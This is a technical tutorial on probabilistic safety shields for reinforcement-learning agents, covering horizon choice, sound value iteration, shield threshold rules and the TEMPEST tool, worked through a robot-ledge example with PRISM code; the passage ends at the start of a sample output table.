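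The method ranks each state by the difference between the optimistic safety estimates of its best and worst actions. It then queries the policy for the actions taken in the top-ranked states, deletes the other actions in those states from the model, and recomputes the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Deleting actions never raises an optimistic estimate or lowers a pessimistic one. A state counts as safe once its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability, and as unsafe once its optimistic estimate is below that probability. The method stops when the gap between the two estimates is small in every state, or when the testing budget runs out.

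Suppose we test the policy "wait in A, back off in L", requiring a safety probability of 0.85 over five steps and stopping when all gaps are below 0.05. Before the first query, the estimates are 0.855 and 0.929 for A, and 0.812 and 0.9 for L, so A has passed but L is undecided. The best and worst actions differ by 0.015 in A and by only 0.003 in L, so the method queries the policy at A first, even though the robot can crash only at the ledge. The policy returns "wait". Deleting "approach" changes the estimates to 0.896 and 0.929 for A, and 0.867 and 0.9 for L. Both states now pass and both gaps are below 0.05, so the method has verified the policy without querying it at the ledge.

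Pranger and colleagues tried this on a grid of 49 cells with lava and slippery tiles. The grid has 196 states, counting the four directions the agent can face. They trained one policy from a single starting position. After checking only 33 of its decisions, the method had classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they picked the states at random and kept everything else the same, they had to check nearly all of them. If the policy makes an unsafe choice in one state, the states that lead to it rise in the next ranking, so the method traces the unsafe region outwards from the lava.

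A second experiment tested policies for steering a drone between buildings in the wind, in a model with 25,517 states. The policies came from a method designed to produce safe ones. At the three lowest of five noise levels, they were safe from every state where the required probability of 0.95 was achievable. At the two highest levels, the analysis found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe although safe behaviour was possible. The ranking made the analysis between 1.7 and 7 times faster than random selection, depending on the noise.

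For larger models, the team grouped similar states and tested only a fifth of each group. In the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states and a horizon of 200 steps, this cut the number of tests by a factor of up to five. Grouping also removes the guarantee, because a group passes if all its tested members do, and an untested member may still be unsafe. Without grouping, the verdicts are proofs about the model, though so far only for deterministic policies. The experiments compare the ranking only with random selection, not with other informed ways of choosing tests.

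### Games

The pessimistic estimate assumes that the agent itself makes the most dangerous choices. In a stochastic game, the agent still acts as safely as it can, and only its opponents do their worst. Kwiatkowska and Parker consider turn-based games, in which each state belongs to a single player who chooses the action there. This changes only the last line of the recursion. For a safe state s,

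```
best(s, h) = max over a of val(s, a, h)   if a protected player moves in s
best(s, h) = min over a of val(s, a, h)   if an opponent moves in s
```

The number of passes and the work per pass stay the same.

In the windy version of the ledge, a gust raises the crash probability of crossing from 0.1 to 0.3, and the minimum is attained when the wind gusts. With five steps to go, crossing has a risk of 0.3 and backing off a risk of 0.085625, so the robot should back off. In the original model, crossing was slightly better because backing off had a risk of 0.10284. That risk is lower in the windy version only because crossing now takes two model steps, so a robot with one step left can start crossing without risk.

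Treating the wind as an opponent is a modelling decision. If we knew that it gusts half the time, we could treat it as chance, and crossing would have a risk of 0.2. Treating it as an opponent doesn't require knowing this probability, but the resulting values may be too cautious, since real wind doesn't choose its gusts to harm the robot.

### Comparison with Q-values

Readers who know reinforcement learning will recognise the form of these calculations. Many learning agents keep a Q-value for each state and action, which is the total reward they expect if they take the action now and follow a given policy, usually the best one, afterwards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. For a finite horizon, the recursion that Balaji and colleagues study becomes

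```
Q(s, a, h) = R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, h − 1)
```

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and all values are 0 when no steps are left. The recursion for safety values has no reward term and no discount. Safety enters only through the 0 for unsafe states and the 1 for safe states at the end of the horizon. The two recursions coincide in one special case. If the robot receives a reward of −1 when it crashes and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, then the Q-value of an action is minus its risk.

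This link no longer holds with discounting, because a late crash counts for less than an early one. With γ = 0.9 and five steps to go, backing off has a Q-value of about −0.089 and crossing has a Q-value of −0.1. An agent that chooses the action with the highest Q-value would therefore back off, although crossing has the lower probability of a crash.

The two kinds of value also come from different sources. A model checker calculates safety values from the transition table. In Q-learning, as Tappler and colleagues describe it, the agent doesn't know the table and adjusts an estimate after each step:

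```
Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))
```

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, and the learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate. The usual version keeps one value for each state and action, regardless of how many steps are left.

Most agents also receive rewards for things other than safety. A Q-value combines all rewards into one expected total, so actions with different risks can have the same Q-value. Suppose the robot gets 1 for docking and −1 for crashing, without a discount. Crossing then has a Q-value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a risk of 0.1. An action that docks the robot with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it stranded but intact would have the same Q-value but a risk of 0.

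## Why use a finite horizon, and how long should it be?

A model checker can evaluate the requirement "never crash" without a time bound. The query `Pmax=? [ G !"unsafe" ]` returns the limit that the h-step values approach as h grows. But shields often use a fixed number of steps. Jansen and colleagues, who chose ten, give three reasons: the probability of a violation over an unbounded run is often one, the errors of a learned model accumulate, and a short horizon leaves fewer states to examine.

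### Is a violation certain in the long run?

The choice of horizon depends on whether the model contains a refuge, meaning a state from which some policy can guarantee safety forever. In a finite MDP, almost every run that never becomes unsafe ends up in a refuge. The highest probability of staying safe forever is therefore the highest probability of reaching a refuge without first becoming unsafe.

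In the ledge example, D is a refuge, so the unbounded risks at the ledge still differ: 0.145 for backing off and 0.1 for crossing. If the docking station instead sends the robot straight back to A for another trip, the model has no refuge. Even a robot that only waits eventually drifts to the ledge, and each visit carries at least a 5 per cent chance of a crash. Every action in A, L and D therefore has an unbounded risk of 1, and no threshold can separate them. Over five steps, the risks at the ledge are 0.103 for backing off and 0.134 for crossing, so a finite horizon makes it possible to rank the actions again.

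Jansen and colleagues' test case, the arcade game Pac-Man, resembles this second version. The game ends when the player has collected all the dots, but their safety model contains only the positions of the player and the ghosts. The modelled game therefore has no successful ending, and an unbounded run lasts longer than any real game. Pranger and Könighofer, by contrast, use an unbounded query for an agent that has to cross slippery tiles without sliding into lava. Their risk limits are as low as 0.001, which an agent can meet only if there is somewhere it can stay safe.

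### Model errors and model size

An error in a transition probability has a larger effect over a longer horizon if a run keeps using that transition, but only up to a point. Suppose the robot slips on 6 per cent of its retreats from the ledge, but the probability in the model is 5 per cent. If the robot alternates between approaching and backing off, the calculated crash probability is one percentage point too low over two steps, four points over ten steps and seven over 36. The gap then shrinks, because both the true and calculated crash probabilities approach 1. An error in the probability for crossing doesn't accumulate in the original model, because the robot crosses only once.

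Giving probability zero to an event that can happen is a more serious mistake. Suppose the model assumes that a docked robot never leaves its station, but something knocks it off with probability 0.001 per step. The true unbounded risk of crossing is then 1, while the model still gives 0.1. Over ten steps the true risk is 0.108, so the model is nearly right. Observations can show that an event is rare, but not that its probability is exactly zero, and an unbounded value can depend entirely on whether it is. This seems to me the best of the three arguments for a finite horizon when the model comes from data, though a short horizon only limits the effect of the mistake and doesn't correct the model.

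A short horizon saves states because we can ignore whatever is out of reach. A robot that moves one cell per step on an open grid can reach at most 221 cells within ten steps, but 20,201 within a hundred. With a second robot moving at the same time, these numbers become about 49,000 and 408 million pairs of positions. Jansen and colleagues therefore build a separate small model for each state in which the agent has to decide, and leave out opponents that are too far away to matter. If we run the loop once over the whole model, a short horizon saves passes but no states. It also saves no states in the ledge example, where the robot can get from A to every other state within two steps.

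### How a short horizon rewards delay

At the ledge, crossing becomes safer than backing off once the horizon reaches five steps. At ten steps, the risk of backing off is 0.143, already close to its value for an unbounded horizon. Backing off looks safe over a few steps because the crossing the robot still has to make falls outside the horizon.

The cause is the first line of the recursion, which gives every safe state the value 1 when no steps are left. A car that will hit a wall one step after the horizon ends therefore gets the same value as a parked car. Any action that delays danger past the end of the horizon gets a higher value for doing so, even if the delay makes the danger worse. An agent that looks up the same h-step values at every step can keep choosing to delay. With a horizon of four, a robot that always takes the action with the highest safety value at the ledge keeps backing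 off until it crashes.

No finite horizon removes the effect. In A, waiting has a lower risk than approaching for every h ≥ 2, although both have an unbounded risk of 0.1. The difference shrinks as h grows and soon becomes negligible. The problem can be more serious in larger models. With three or four ghosts, Jansen and colleagues found that a ten-step horizon was too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled.

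### Choosing h

The horizon should be at least long enough for the agent to reach a refuge. The robot can dock within two steps from A and one from L, so h should be at least 2. The ranking at the ledge is still wrong at h = 2, 3 and 4, so the horizon also has to be long enough for postponing a danger to become as risky as facing it.

We can also increase h until the ranking of the actions stops changing. This takes little extra computation, because computing the risks for one horizon also gives them for every shorter one. But a ranking can stay the same for a long time and then change. If backing off caused a crash with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, it would be the safer action for every horizon up to 30 steps, and crossing would be safer from 31 steps on. Somebody who compared the rankings at 10, 20 and 30 steps might therefore stop too early. In the original example, the risk of backing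 off passes 0.1 at five steps. The order can't reverse after that, because the risk of an action never falls as the horizon grows and the risk of crossing stays at 0.1.

A third method changes the requirement. Instead of asking only that the robot be safe for h steps, we also ask that it end in a refuge. In the recursion this means starting with the value 1 for D alone and 0 for A, L and X. For backing off at the ledge, the two versions give these risks:

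| Horizon h | Risk of "back" if any safe final state is acceptable | Risk of "back" if the robot must end docked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.07375 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.085625 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.10284 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.14326 | 0.145 |

Crossing has a risk of 0.1 in both versions at every horizon. With the requirement on the final state, crossing is therefore the better action from the first step, and the risk of backing off reaches its unbounded-horizon value after three steps. The stricter requirement is useless in a model without a refuge, and it fails when the horizon is too short to reach one. For example, in A with one step to go, both actions have a "risk" of 1, although the robot is in no danger during that step.

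Published horizons range from 10 steps, in Jansen and colleagues' work, to 200, for the game Skiing. Pranger and Könighofer's sample query uses 15. A step can represent different things in different models. Pranger and Könighofer's training demonstrations use no time limit, which avoids having to choose h but makes the computation harder.

### Computing unbounded values

*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges et al., 2026) compares three families of algorithms for this task. Linear programming assigns an unknown to each state and a linear inequality to each action, and a solver can find the optimum in polynomial time. Policy iteration starts with any policy, calculates its values, switches to the best action under those values in each state, and repeats until nothing changes. If we start with "wait in A, back off in L", which has a risk of 1,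 the first round switches the action at the ledge to "cross", and the second changes nothing.

Value iteration runs the same passes as the finite-horizon loop, but without a fixed number of them. Some variant of it is the default in every model checker that took part in the field's main tool competition. It approaches the unbounded values but generally never reaches them, so it needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance, typically 0.000001, from one pass to the next.

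This rule can fail badly. Suppose a system in some state moves to an unsafe state with probability 0.0000001, moves to a permanently safe state with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The system eventually leaves, and both exits are equally likely, so the true risk is 0.5. Value iteration starts with a risk of 0, and the first pass raises it to 0.0000001. This change is smaller than the tolerance, so the program stops and returns a risk of practically zero. Some tools use a relative tolerance, which compares the change with the value itself. In this example, such a tool runs for about 910,000 passes and stops at a risk of 0.083.

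The first of these wrong answers is the exact risk for a horizon of one step, and the second is the risk for about 910,000 steps. A program that stops too early returns the value for a finite horizon that nobody chose. It therefore underestimates the risk from dangers that develop slowly, as a short horizon does.

The rule would be sound with discounting, because each pass would then shrink the remaining error by a known factor, so a small change would imply a small error. Hartmanns and colleagues point out that this argument does not hold for undiscounted probabilities. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, write that the tolerance has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the error of the result. They add that the result is accurate enough on most case studies anyway, which helps explain why the problem went unnoticed for so long. But the problem also occurs outside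 extreme examples. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm with a tolerance of 0.000001 on a small MDP where the correct probability was 0.75, and both tools returned 0.7248.

### Bounds from both sides

A sound method has to bound the true value from above as well as below. Interval iteration does this by running value iteration on two lists of values. For risks, one list starts at 0 and the other at 1 in every state whose value is still unknown. The true value always lies between the two, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), two groups discovered this method independently, and all earlier implementations relied on stopping rules without a guarantee.

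The two columns of the table above are an example of interval iteration. After five passes, the risk of backing off over an unbounded horizon is known to be between 0.103 and 0.145, which is enough to prove that crossing is safer. After 21 passes, the bounds differ by less than a millionth.

In the upper list, an initial risk of 1 for D would never change, because the only action in D leads back to D. The program therefore first searches the graph of transitions for the refuges and sets their risk to 0. Hartmanns and Kaminski explain that such searches suffice for minimum probabilities, which a shield uses. For maximum probabilities, the program also has to merge each end component, a group of states in which some policy can circulate forever, into a single state.

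Interval iteration is reliable but can be slow. On Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP, it took about 300,000 passes. In the example whose true risk is 0.5, each pass multiplies the gap between the bounds by 0.9999998, so guaranteeing an error below a millionth takes about 66 million passes.

Quatmann and Katoen's alternative, sound value iteration, makes use of the probability that a run is still undecided. With a single policy, it works as follows:

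1. For each undecided state, calculate the probability p of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, and the probability q of still being undecided after k steps.
2. Calculate p / (1 − q) for each of these states. The largest result is an upper bound on all their risks and the smallest is a lower bound.
3. For the state of interest, add p to q times each of these bounds. This gives an upper and a lower bound on its risk.
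4. Increase k until the two bounds are close enough.

The second step is correct because of a bound on v, the highest risk of any undecided state. A run from the state with that risk becomes unsafe within k steps with probability p, or is still undecided with probability q and then has a risk of at most v. So v ≤ p + q × v, which gives v ≤ p / (1 − q). In the slow example, p is 0.0000001 and 1 − q is 0.0000002 after one pass, so both bounds are already exactly 0.5. The method needs more care when there are several actions, because the best actions for k steps may not be the best in the long run, as at the ledge. On Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks, it was about 20 per cent faster than interval iteration on average. It originally also required merging end components. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) extended it to models that contain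 end components and to stochastic games.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration until the changes are small, as usual, but then checks the result. The program guesses an upper bound by adding the tolerance to every value, and applies another pass to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. If all values rise, or one falls below its lower bound, the program returns to ordinary value iteration with a smaller tolerance. In the slow example, the first guess is 0.0000011 and the next pass raises it to about 0.0000012, so the program rejects the guess and continues.

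In theory this procedure may never end, because a correct upper bound can fail the test. It did end on every benchmark Hartmanns and Kaminski tried, usually taking less than 50 per cent longer than ordinary value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues consider value iteration, including the optimistic kind, a sensible default, though other algorithms do better on some models. Pranger and Könighofer's Python interface to TEMPEST now selects sound methods automatically for MDPs and games.

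All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic and bug-free code. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contained an omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models. Their program for interval iteration controls the direction of rounding to keep the bounds valid, and they used a proof assistant to prove it correct down to low-level code. It is about as fast as unverified tools.

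A finite horizon needs none of these stopping rules, because h passes are enough for a horizon of h steps. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) describes how each pass turns the probabilities for t steps into those for t + 1 steps. For the slow example and a horizon of 30, the computed risk is 0.000003, which is correct for 30 steps except for rounding errors. With a few outcomes per action, these errors add up to perhaps 10⁻¹⁴ over the 30 passes.

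## How do the values become a set of safe actions?

To restrict an agent, a shield needs both a table of safety values and a rule that turns the values in each state into a list of allowed actions. The oldest such rule does not use probabilities.

### Shields without probabilities

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that treats the environment as an opponent. Its model lists the possible next states after each action, but not their probabilities. An action is safe if it can lead only to states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Game theorists call the set of these states the winning region.

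A program finds the winning region by working backward. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds any state where every available action could lead into the set. It repeats this step until the set stops growing. The states outside the set form the winning region.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a tank that holds 100 litres of water. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the controller is allowed to close it again, so the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93 litres.

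No shield with the same guarantee can allow more actions than this classical shield, because any other action would let the environment force a violation. The agent can combine the allowed actions in any order, because each leads to a state that again has a safe action.

In the ledge example, D is the only refuge, so the classical shield allows no action in A or L. This would be true even if the robot slipped only once in a million moves, because the model records only that a slip is possible.

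*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictive the classical shield is in models where a completely safe policy exists. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, an agent trained without regard to safety fell into the pit with probability 0.125. The classical shield reduced this to zero, but let through only 2 per cent of the agent's choices. In a model of a delivery drone, it let through 21 per cent.

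### Four threshold rules

A probabilistic shield allows actions with some risk, and a threshold determines how much. Let v be the safety value of an action for the chosen horizon, and let r = 1 − v be its risk. Let v* be the highest safety value of any action in the same state, so that r* = 1 − v* is the lowest risk.

| Rule | An action passes if | Equivalent limit on its risk |
|---|---|---|
| absolute | v ≥ γ | r ≤ 1 − γ |
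| relative | v ≥ λ × v* | r ≤ r* + (1 − λ) × v* |
| δ-shield | δ × r ≤ r* | r ≤ r* / δ, if δ > 0 |
| additive | v ≥ v* − κ | r ≤ r* + κ |

All four thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Raising γ, λ or δ makes the shield stricter, while raising κ makes it more permissive. Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) define the absolute and relative rules for their tool in *TEMPEST*. The δ-shield comes from Jansen and colleagues, who wanted a rule for states where every action is dangerous but one is less dangerous than the rest. Their notation is easy to misread, because their "val" is a risk and their λ is an absolute limit on it.

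The relative rule uses the ratio of the actions' safety values, while the δ-shield uses the ratio of their risks. Suppose two actions have risks of 0.001 and 0.01. The second risk is ten times the first, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.8 blocks the second action. The safety values are 0.999 and 0.99, which differ by less than 1 per cent, so the relative rule with λ = 0.95 allows both.

The next table gives the highest risk that each rule accepts, depending on the lowest risk in the state.

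| Lowest risk in the state | γ = 0.92 | λ = 0.95 | δ = 0.8 | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0975 | 0.0625 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | no action passes | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | no action passes | 0.905 | 1 | 0.91 |

The δ-shield is strictest in states where the lowest risk is 0. There, an action with risk r passes only if δ × r ≤ 0, so for every δ above 0, r must also be 0. Suppose the ledge had a handrail that the robot could hold at L without any danger. The δ-shield would then block both "back" and "cross", however small their risks were, and the robot would hold on forever. The relative rule with λ = 0.85 would still allow both moves.

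At the other extreme, the δ-shield blocks no actions once the lowest risk is at least δ. For example, with δ = 0.8 and a lowest risk of 0.9, the shield allows even an action that is certain to cause a crash.

If the horizon is unbounded and a run starts in a state where the lowest risk is 0, the δ-shield blocks every risky action for the whole run, because the actions it allows lead only to states where the lowest risk is again 0. All of Heck and colleagues' benchmark models start in such a state, and the δ-shield blocked every risky choice in them, as the classical shield does.

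An additive margin avoids this problem, but the margin is hard to choose. In many of Heck and colleagues' tests, the additive version behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. In a power-management model, it allowed practically every choice of an agent that ignored safety, and the probability of a violation stayed at 0.479. But with an agent that steered a drone at random, it reduced the probability of a violation from 0.962 to 0.052 while allowing 84 per cent of the agent's choices.

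### The rules at the ledge

With a horizon of three steps, the safety values at L are 0.92625 for "back" and 0.9 for "cross". "Back" is the safer action and passes all four tests. For "cross", the results are:

- With γ = 0.92, the shield blocks it, because 0.9 is below 0.92.
- With λ = 0.95, the limit is 0.95 × 0.92625 = 0.88, so the shield allows it.
- With δ = 0.8, the test compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with the lowest risk, 0.07375. The shield blocks it, because 0.08 is larger.
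- With κ = 0.01, the limit is 0.91625, so the shield blocks it.

The sets of allowed actions change with the horizon, although the thresholds stay the same:

| Horizon h | γ = 0.92 | λ = 0.95 | δ = 0.8 | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | back | back | back | back |
| 3 | back | both | back | back |
| 4 | none | both | both | back |
| 5 | none | both | both | both |

With a horizon of one step, all the rules block crossing. As the horizon grows, the risk of backing off approaches and then exceeds the risk of crossing, so the three rules that compare actions eventually allow both. The absolute rule requires each action to reach a fixed threshold of 0.92, and from four steps on, neither does. Anyone who lengthens the horizon of a shield with an absolute threshold therefore has to check the threshold again.

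### When no action passes

The relative rule, the δ-shield and the additive rule always allow the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available. Jansen and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, their shield does not change the lowest risk in any state.

They state this result for the unbounded risk, but it can fail for a finite horizon if the shield uses the same h-step values at every step. With h = 5 and δ = 1, the shield only allows the robot to wait in A and cross at L. Its five-step risk from A is 0.094, compared with 0.071 for the best policy without a shield. The best policy backs off at the ledge when few steps are left, which the shield does not allow.

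With an absolute threshold, the designer has to plan for states where no action passes. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement if possible, or else using a fallback. One fallback is a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing. This is easy to implement, but somebody has to check that it is suitable wherever the agent might need it. At the ledge, for example, "back" is the riskier of the two actions for horizons of five steps or more, even though it seems the natural choice.

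Another fallback is to allow only the safest action. This keeps the risk as low as possible but leaves the agent no choice, even when two actions are almost equally safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the additive rule as a fallback instead. Its shield first applies an absolute limit on risk, 0.05 by default. If no action passes, the shield allows every action whose safety value is within κ = 0.01 of the best.

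At L with h = 5 and γ = 0.92, the safest-action fallback forces the robot to cross. The fallback with κ = 0.01 lets it either cross or back off, because their safety values differ by 0.003. With h = 4, the difference is 0.014 and both fallbacks force the robot to back off.

If a shield combines an absolute limit with an additive fallback, the agent can have more actions available in a slightly more dangerous state near the limit. Suppose the best action in a state has a safety value of 0.951 and another has 0.94. With Brorholt and colleagues' default settings, the best action passes the main test and the shield blocks the other. If the best value drops to 0.949, no action passes, so the fallback applies and the action with 0.94 becomes available. Using the safest action as the fallback avoids this.

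A shield may also end up using its fallback most of the time. Brorholt and colleagues' shield estimates the transition probabilities during training and initially treats unexplored actions as dangerous, so it relied mostly on the fallback for the first 1,000 episodes. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, it continued to do so after that, and 8.3 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. Errors in the estimated probabilities may have contributed, but a 5 per cent limit does little to constrain the policy if the shield usually cannot apply it.

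### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and the agent picks the one it rates highest. A post-shield checks the action after the agent has chosen, passes it to the environment if it is allowed, and replaces it otherwise. In experiments with TEMPEST, Pranger and colleagues found that both kinds took the same time to compute.

A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. This is simple in Q-learning with a table, where the agent only has to ignore the entries for those actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several algorithms based on neural networks, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization, have "masked" versions that can exclude forbidden actions. Without such a version, a pre-shield can be hard to add. A post-shield needs only the agent's output, so it works with almost any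 agent, including one whose code can't be changed.

Heck and colleagues show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. A post-shield defines a pre-shield that lists the choices the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires deciding what to execute in place of a blocked choice, and they use the safest actions.

Their definitions also cover agents that choose at random, by testing the average risk under the agent's distribution over actions. At L with h = 3 and δ = 0.8, their version of the δ-shield would block an agent that always crosses but allow one that crosses with probability up to 0.70. If the probability is higher, the shield makes the robot back off.

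Replacing an action can distort what the agent learns. Suppose the robot chooses "cross" at the ledge and a post-shield makes it back off instead. When it backs off, it slips and crashes 5 per cent of the time. If the learning algorithm records these outcomes under "cross", the robot learns that crossing causes an immediate crash 5 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. To prevent this, Könighofer and colleagues assign the reward to the action that the agent carried out.

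The algorithm still needs some estimate for the action that the shield blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two possibilities:

- The blocked action receives a penalty. The agent can then learn to avoid it without ever suffering the consequences, but there is no guarantee that it will.
- The blocked action receives the same reward as its replacement. "Cross" then has the same estimate as "back", which is harmless while the shield is active, because choosing "cross" really does make the robot back off.

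In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Removing it is more dangerous if training assigned the replacement's reward to the blocked action, since the agent may have learned to choose the blocked action routinely.

A post-shield can also slow exploration, because it may replace each new action the agent tries with the same safe one. To reduce this effect, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. They tested this on a grid with a moving obstacle, comparing rankings of one and three actions, each with and without a penalty. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. This is a single small example, but it suggests that how a shield replaces actions can affect the result of learning as well as its speed.

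Learning algorithms that converge to an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs also do so with a shield, if the shield's behaviour does not change. The agent is then in effect learning in another MDP, where "cross" at the ledge has the same effects as "back". If a post-shield picks replacement actions at random, Alshiekh and colleagues require the probability of each replacement to stay constant over time.

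### Setting and loosening the threshold

An absolute limit is the easiest to explain to people outside the field. Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi whose collision probability must not exceed 0.5 per cent, which corresponds to γ = 0.995. The shield applies this limit to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole journey can be higher.

The safety values do not depend on the threshold, so a designer can compute them once, try many thresholds on the stored table, and count the states each threshold leaves without an action. At L with h = 3, the result of the absolute rule changes only at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.92625. Both actions pass up to 0.9, only "back" passes above 0.9 and up to 0.92625, and neither passes above 0.92625.

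Könighofer and colleagues tested how the limit on risk affects learning. A simulated drone had to deliver a package in a grid of buildings, and in each cell the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course. The horizon was 20 steps, and the limits were 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. With a limit of 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building and earned a lower final reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly more distance from them than a drone without a shield. It also learned faster and earned higher rewards than with a limit of 0 or no shield. The best limit may be different for other tasks.

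A threshold that is too strict can stop the agent from making progress. With h = 3 and δ = 0.8, the robot at the ledge may only back off, so it never docks. Jansen and colleagues handle such cases with "iterative weakening". When the agent's progress stalls, their shield lowers δ slightly, then restores the old value as soon as the agent makes progress again. At the ledge, lowering δ to 0.7 lets the robot cross, because 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 is below the lowest risk of 0.07375. The shield only has to repeat the comparison with the new δ, since the stored risks stay the same.

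At the ledge, weakening the shield leads to the better decision, because the three-step horizon makes crossing look worse than it is. But an agent can also have a good reason to stand still. If a taxi is waiting for a gap in the traffic, a shield that becomes more permissive the longer the taxi waits may eventually let it pull out too early. A minimum value for δ would limit this danger. Jansen and colleagues' experiments do not show how much weakening helps, because they compared a shield that included weakening with no shield. On their smallest Pac-Man maze, the win rate during training was 4 per cent without the shield and 84 per cent with it.

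Researchers also disagree about how a threshold should change during training. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing it gradually as the agent becomes more competent, and tightening it if the agent starts to approach unsafe regions. Brorholt and colleagues propose, as future work, starting with a permissive shield to encourage exploration and making it stricter later. The right order probably depends on where training takes place. A permissive start makes sense in a simulator, where early crashes do little harm, but a physical robot needs the most protection early in training, when it has learned the least.

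Any such change breaks the condition that the shield's behaviour stays fixed, so the agent has to adapt to new rules partway through its training. Brorholt and colleagues observed the effect of a changing shield, although theirs changed because of new estimates of the transition probabilities. In three of their five environments, the agent's reward dropped after the first update and recovered as the agent adjusted to the new shield.

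## What does TEMPEST do, step by step?

TEMPEST turns a model and a safety property into a table of allowed actions. Pranger and colleagues presented it in 2021 as an open-source extension of Storm, written in C++. They added algorithms for stochastic games and a way to write the shield's type and threshold into the property.

### The ledge example as a PRISM model

TEMPEST reads models in the language of PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for stochastic games. An MDP is a game with a single player, so the ledge example needs only one, here called "shield":

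```
smg

player shield
  [wait], [approach], [back], [cross], [stay]
endplayer

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 away, 1 ledge, 2 docked, 3 crashed

  [wait]     s=0  -> 0.5 : (s'=0) + 0.5 : (s'=1);
  [approach] s=0  -> 1 : (s'=1);
  [back]     s=1  -> 0.95 : (s'=0) + 0.05 : (s'=3);
  [cross]    s=1  -> 0.9 : (s'=2) + 0.1 : (s'=3);
  [stay]     s>=2 -> 1 : (s'=s);
endmodule

label "unsafe" = (s=3);
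```

The five lines with arrows are guarded commands. Each has an action name, a condition for when the action is available, and a list of possible updates with their probabilities, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the format. In an update, `s'` is the value of `s` after the step. The "cross" line means that a robot at the ledge may cross, and that it then docks with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1.

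One command covers every state that satisfies its condition, so a short file can describe a large model. For example, the last command covers both D and X.

The player block assigns actions to players. PRISM-games checks that all the actions available in a state belong to the same player, then assigns the state to that player. To include the wind from the earlier version of the example, we would add a second player with the actions "calm" and "gust", and a fifth value of s for the exposed state.

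### The property

Pranger and colleagues give this example of a property for a pre-shield:

```
<PreSafety, gamma=0.9> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
```

- `PreSafety` requests a pre-shield, and `PostSafety` would request a post-shield.
- `gamma=0.9` sets an absolute threshold. Writing `lambda=0.95` instead would set a relative one.
- `<<shield>>` names the players who try to keep the system safe, as in rPATL.
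- The rest is an ordinary query for the highest probability of avoiding a crash for 14 steps.

By the paper's definition, the shield blocks every action with a safety value below γ, so the highest crash probability it accepts in this example is 0.1. The paper describes the allowed actions as those that "do not cause a crash with a maximal probability of 0.9", which could be misread as accepting a crash probability of 0.9.

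For the ledge we use the label "unsafe" and a threshold of 0.89:

```
<PreSafety, gamma=0.89> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !"unsafe" ]
```

If the threshold were 0.9, the safety value of crossing would exactly equal it, and a rounding error could change whether the shield allows crossing.

### From the model to the table

A run on the ledge example goes through these steps:

1. TEMPEST expands the file into a list of four states and nine transitions.
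2. Value iteration starts with 1 for A, L and D and 0 for X. After 13 passes, the values are 0.90011 for A, 0.9 for L, 1 for D and 0 for X.
3. The last pass gives the safety value of each action for 14 steps. "Wait" gets 0.5 × 0.90011 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90006, "approach" 0.9, "back" 0.95 × 0.90011 = 0.8551 and "cross" 0.9.
4. TEMPEST compares each value with 0.89. Only "back" fails in A and L.
5. TEMPEST writes the allowed actions and their values to a file.

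The following table is worked by hand, in the format of the paper's sample output:

```
Pre-Safety-Shield with absolute comparison (gamma = 0.89):
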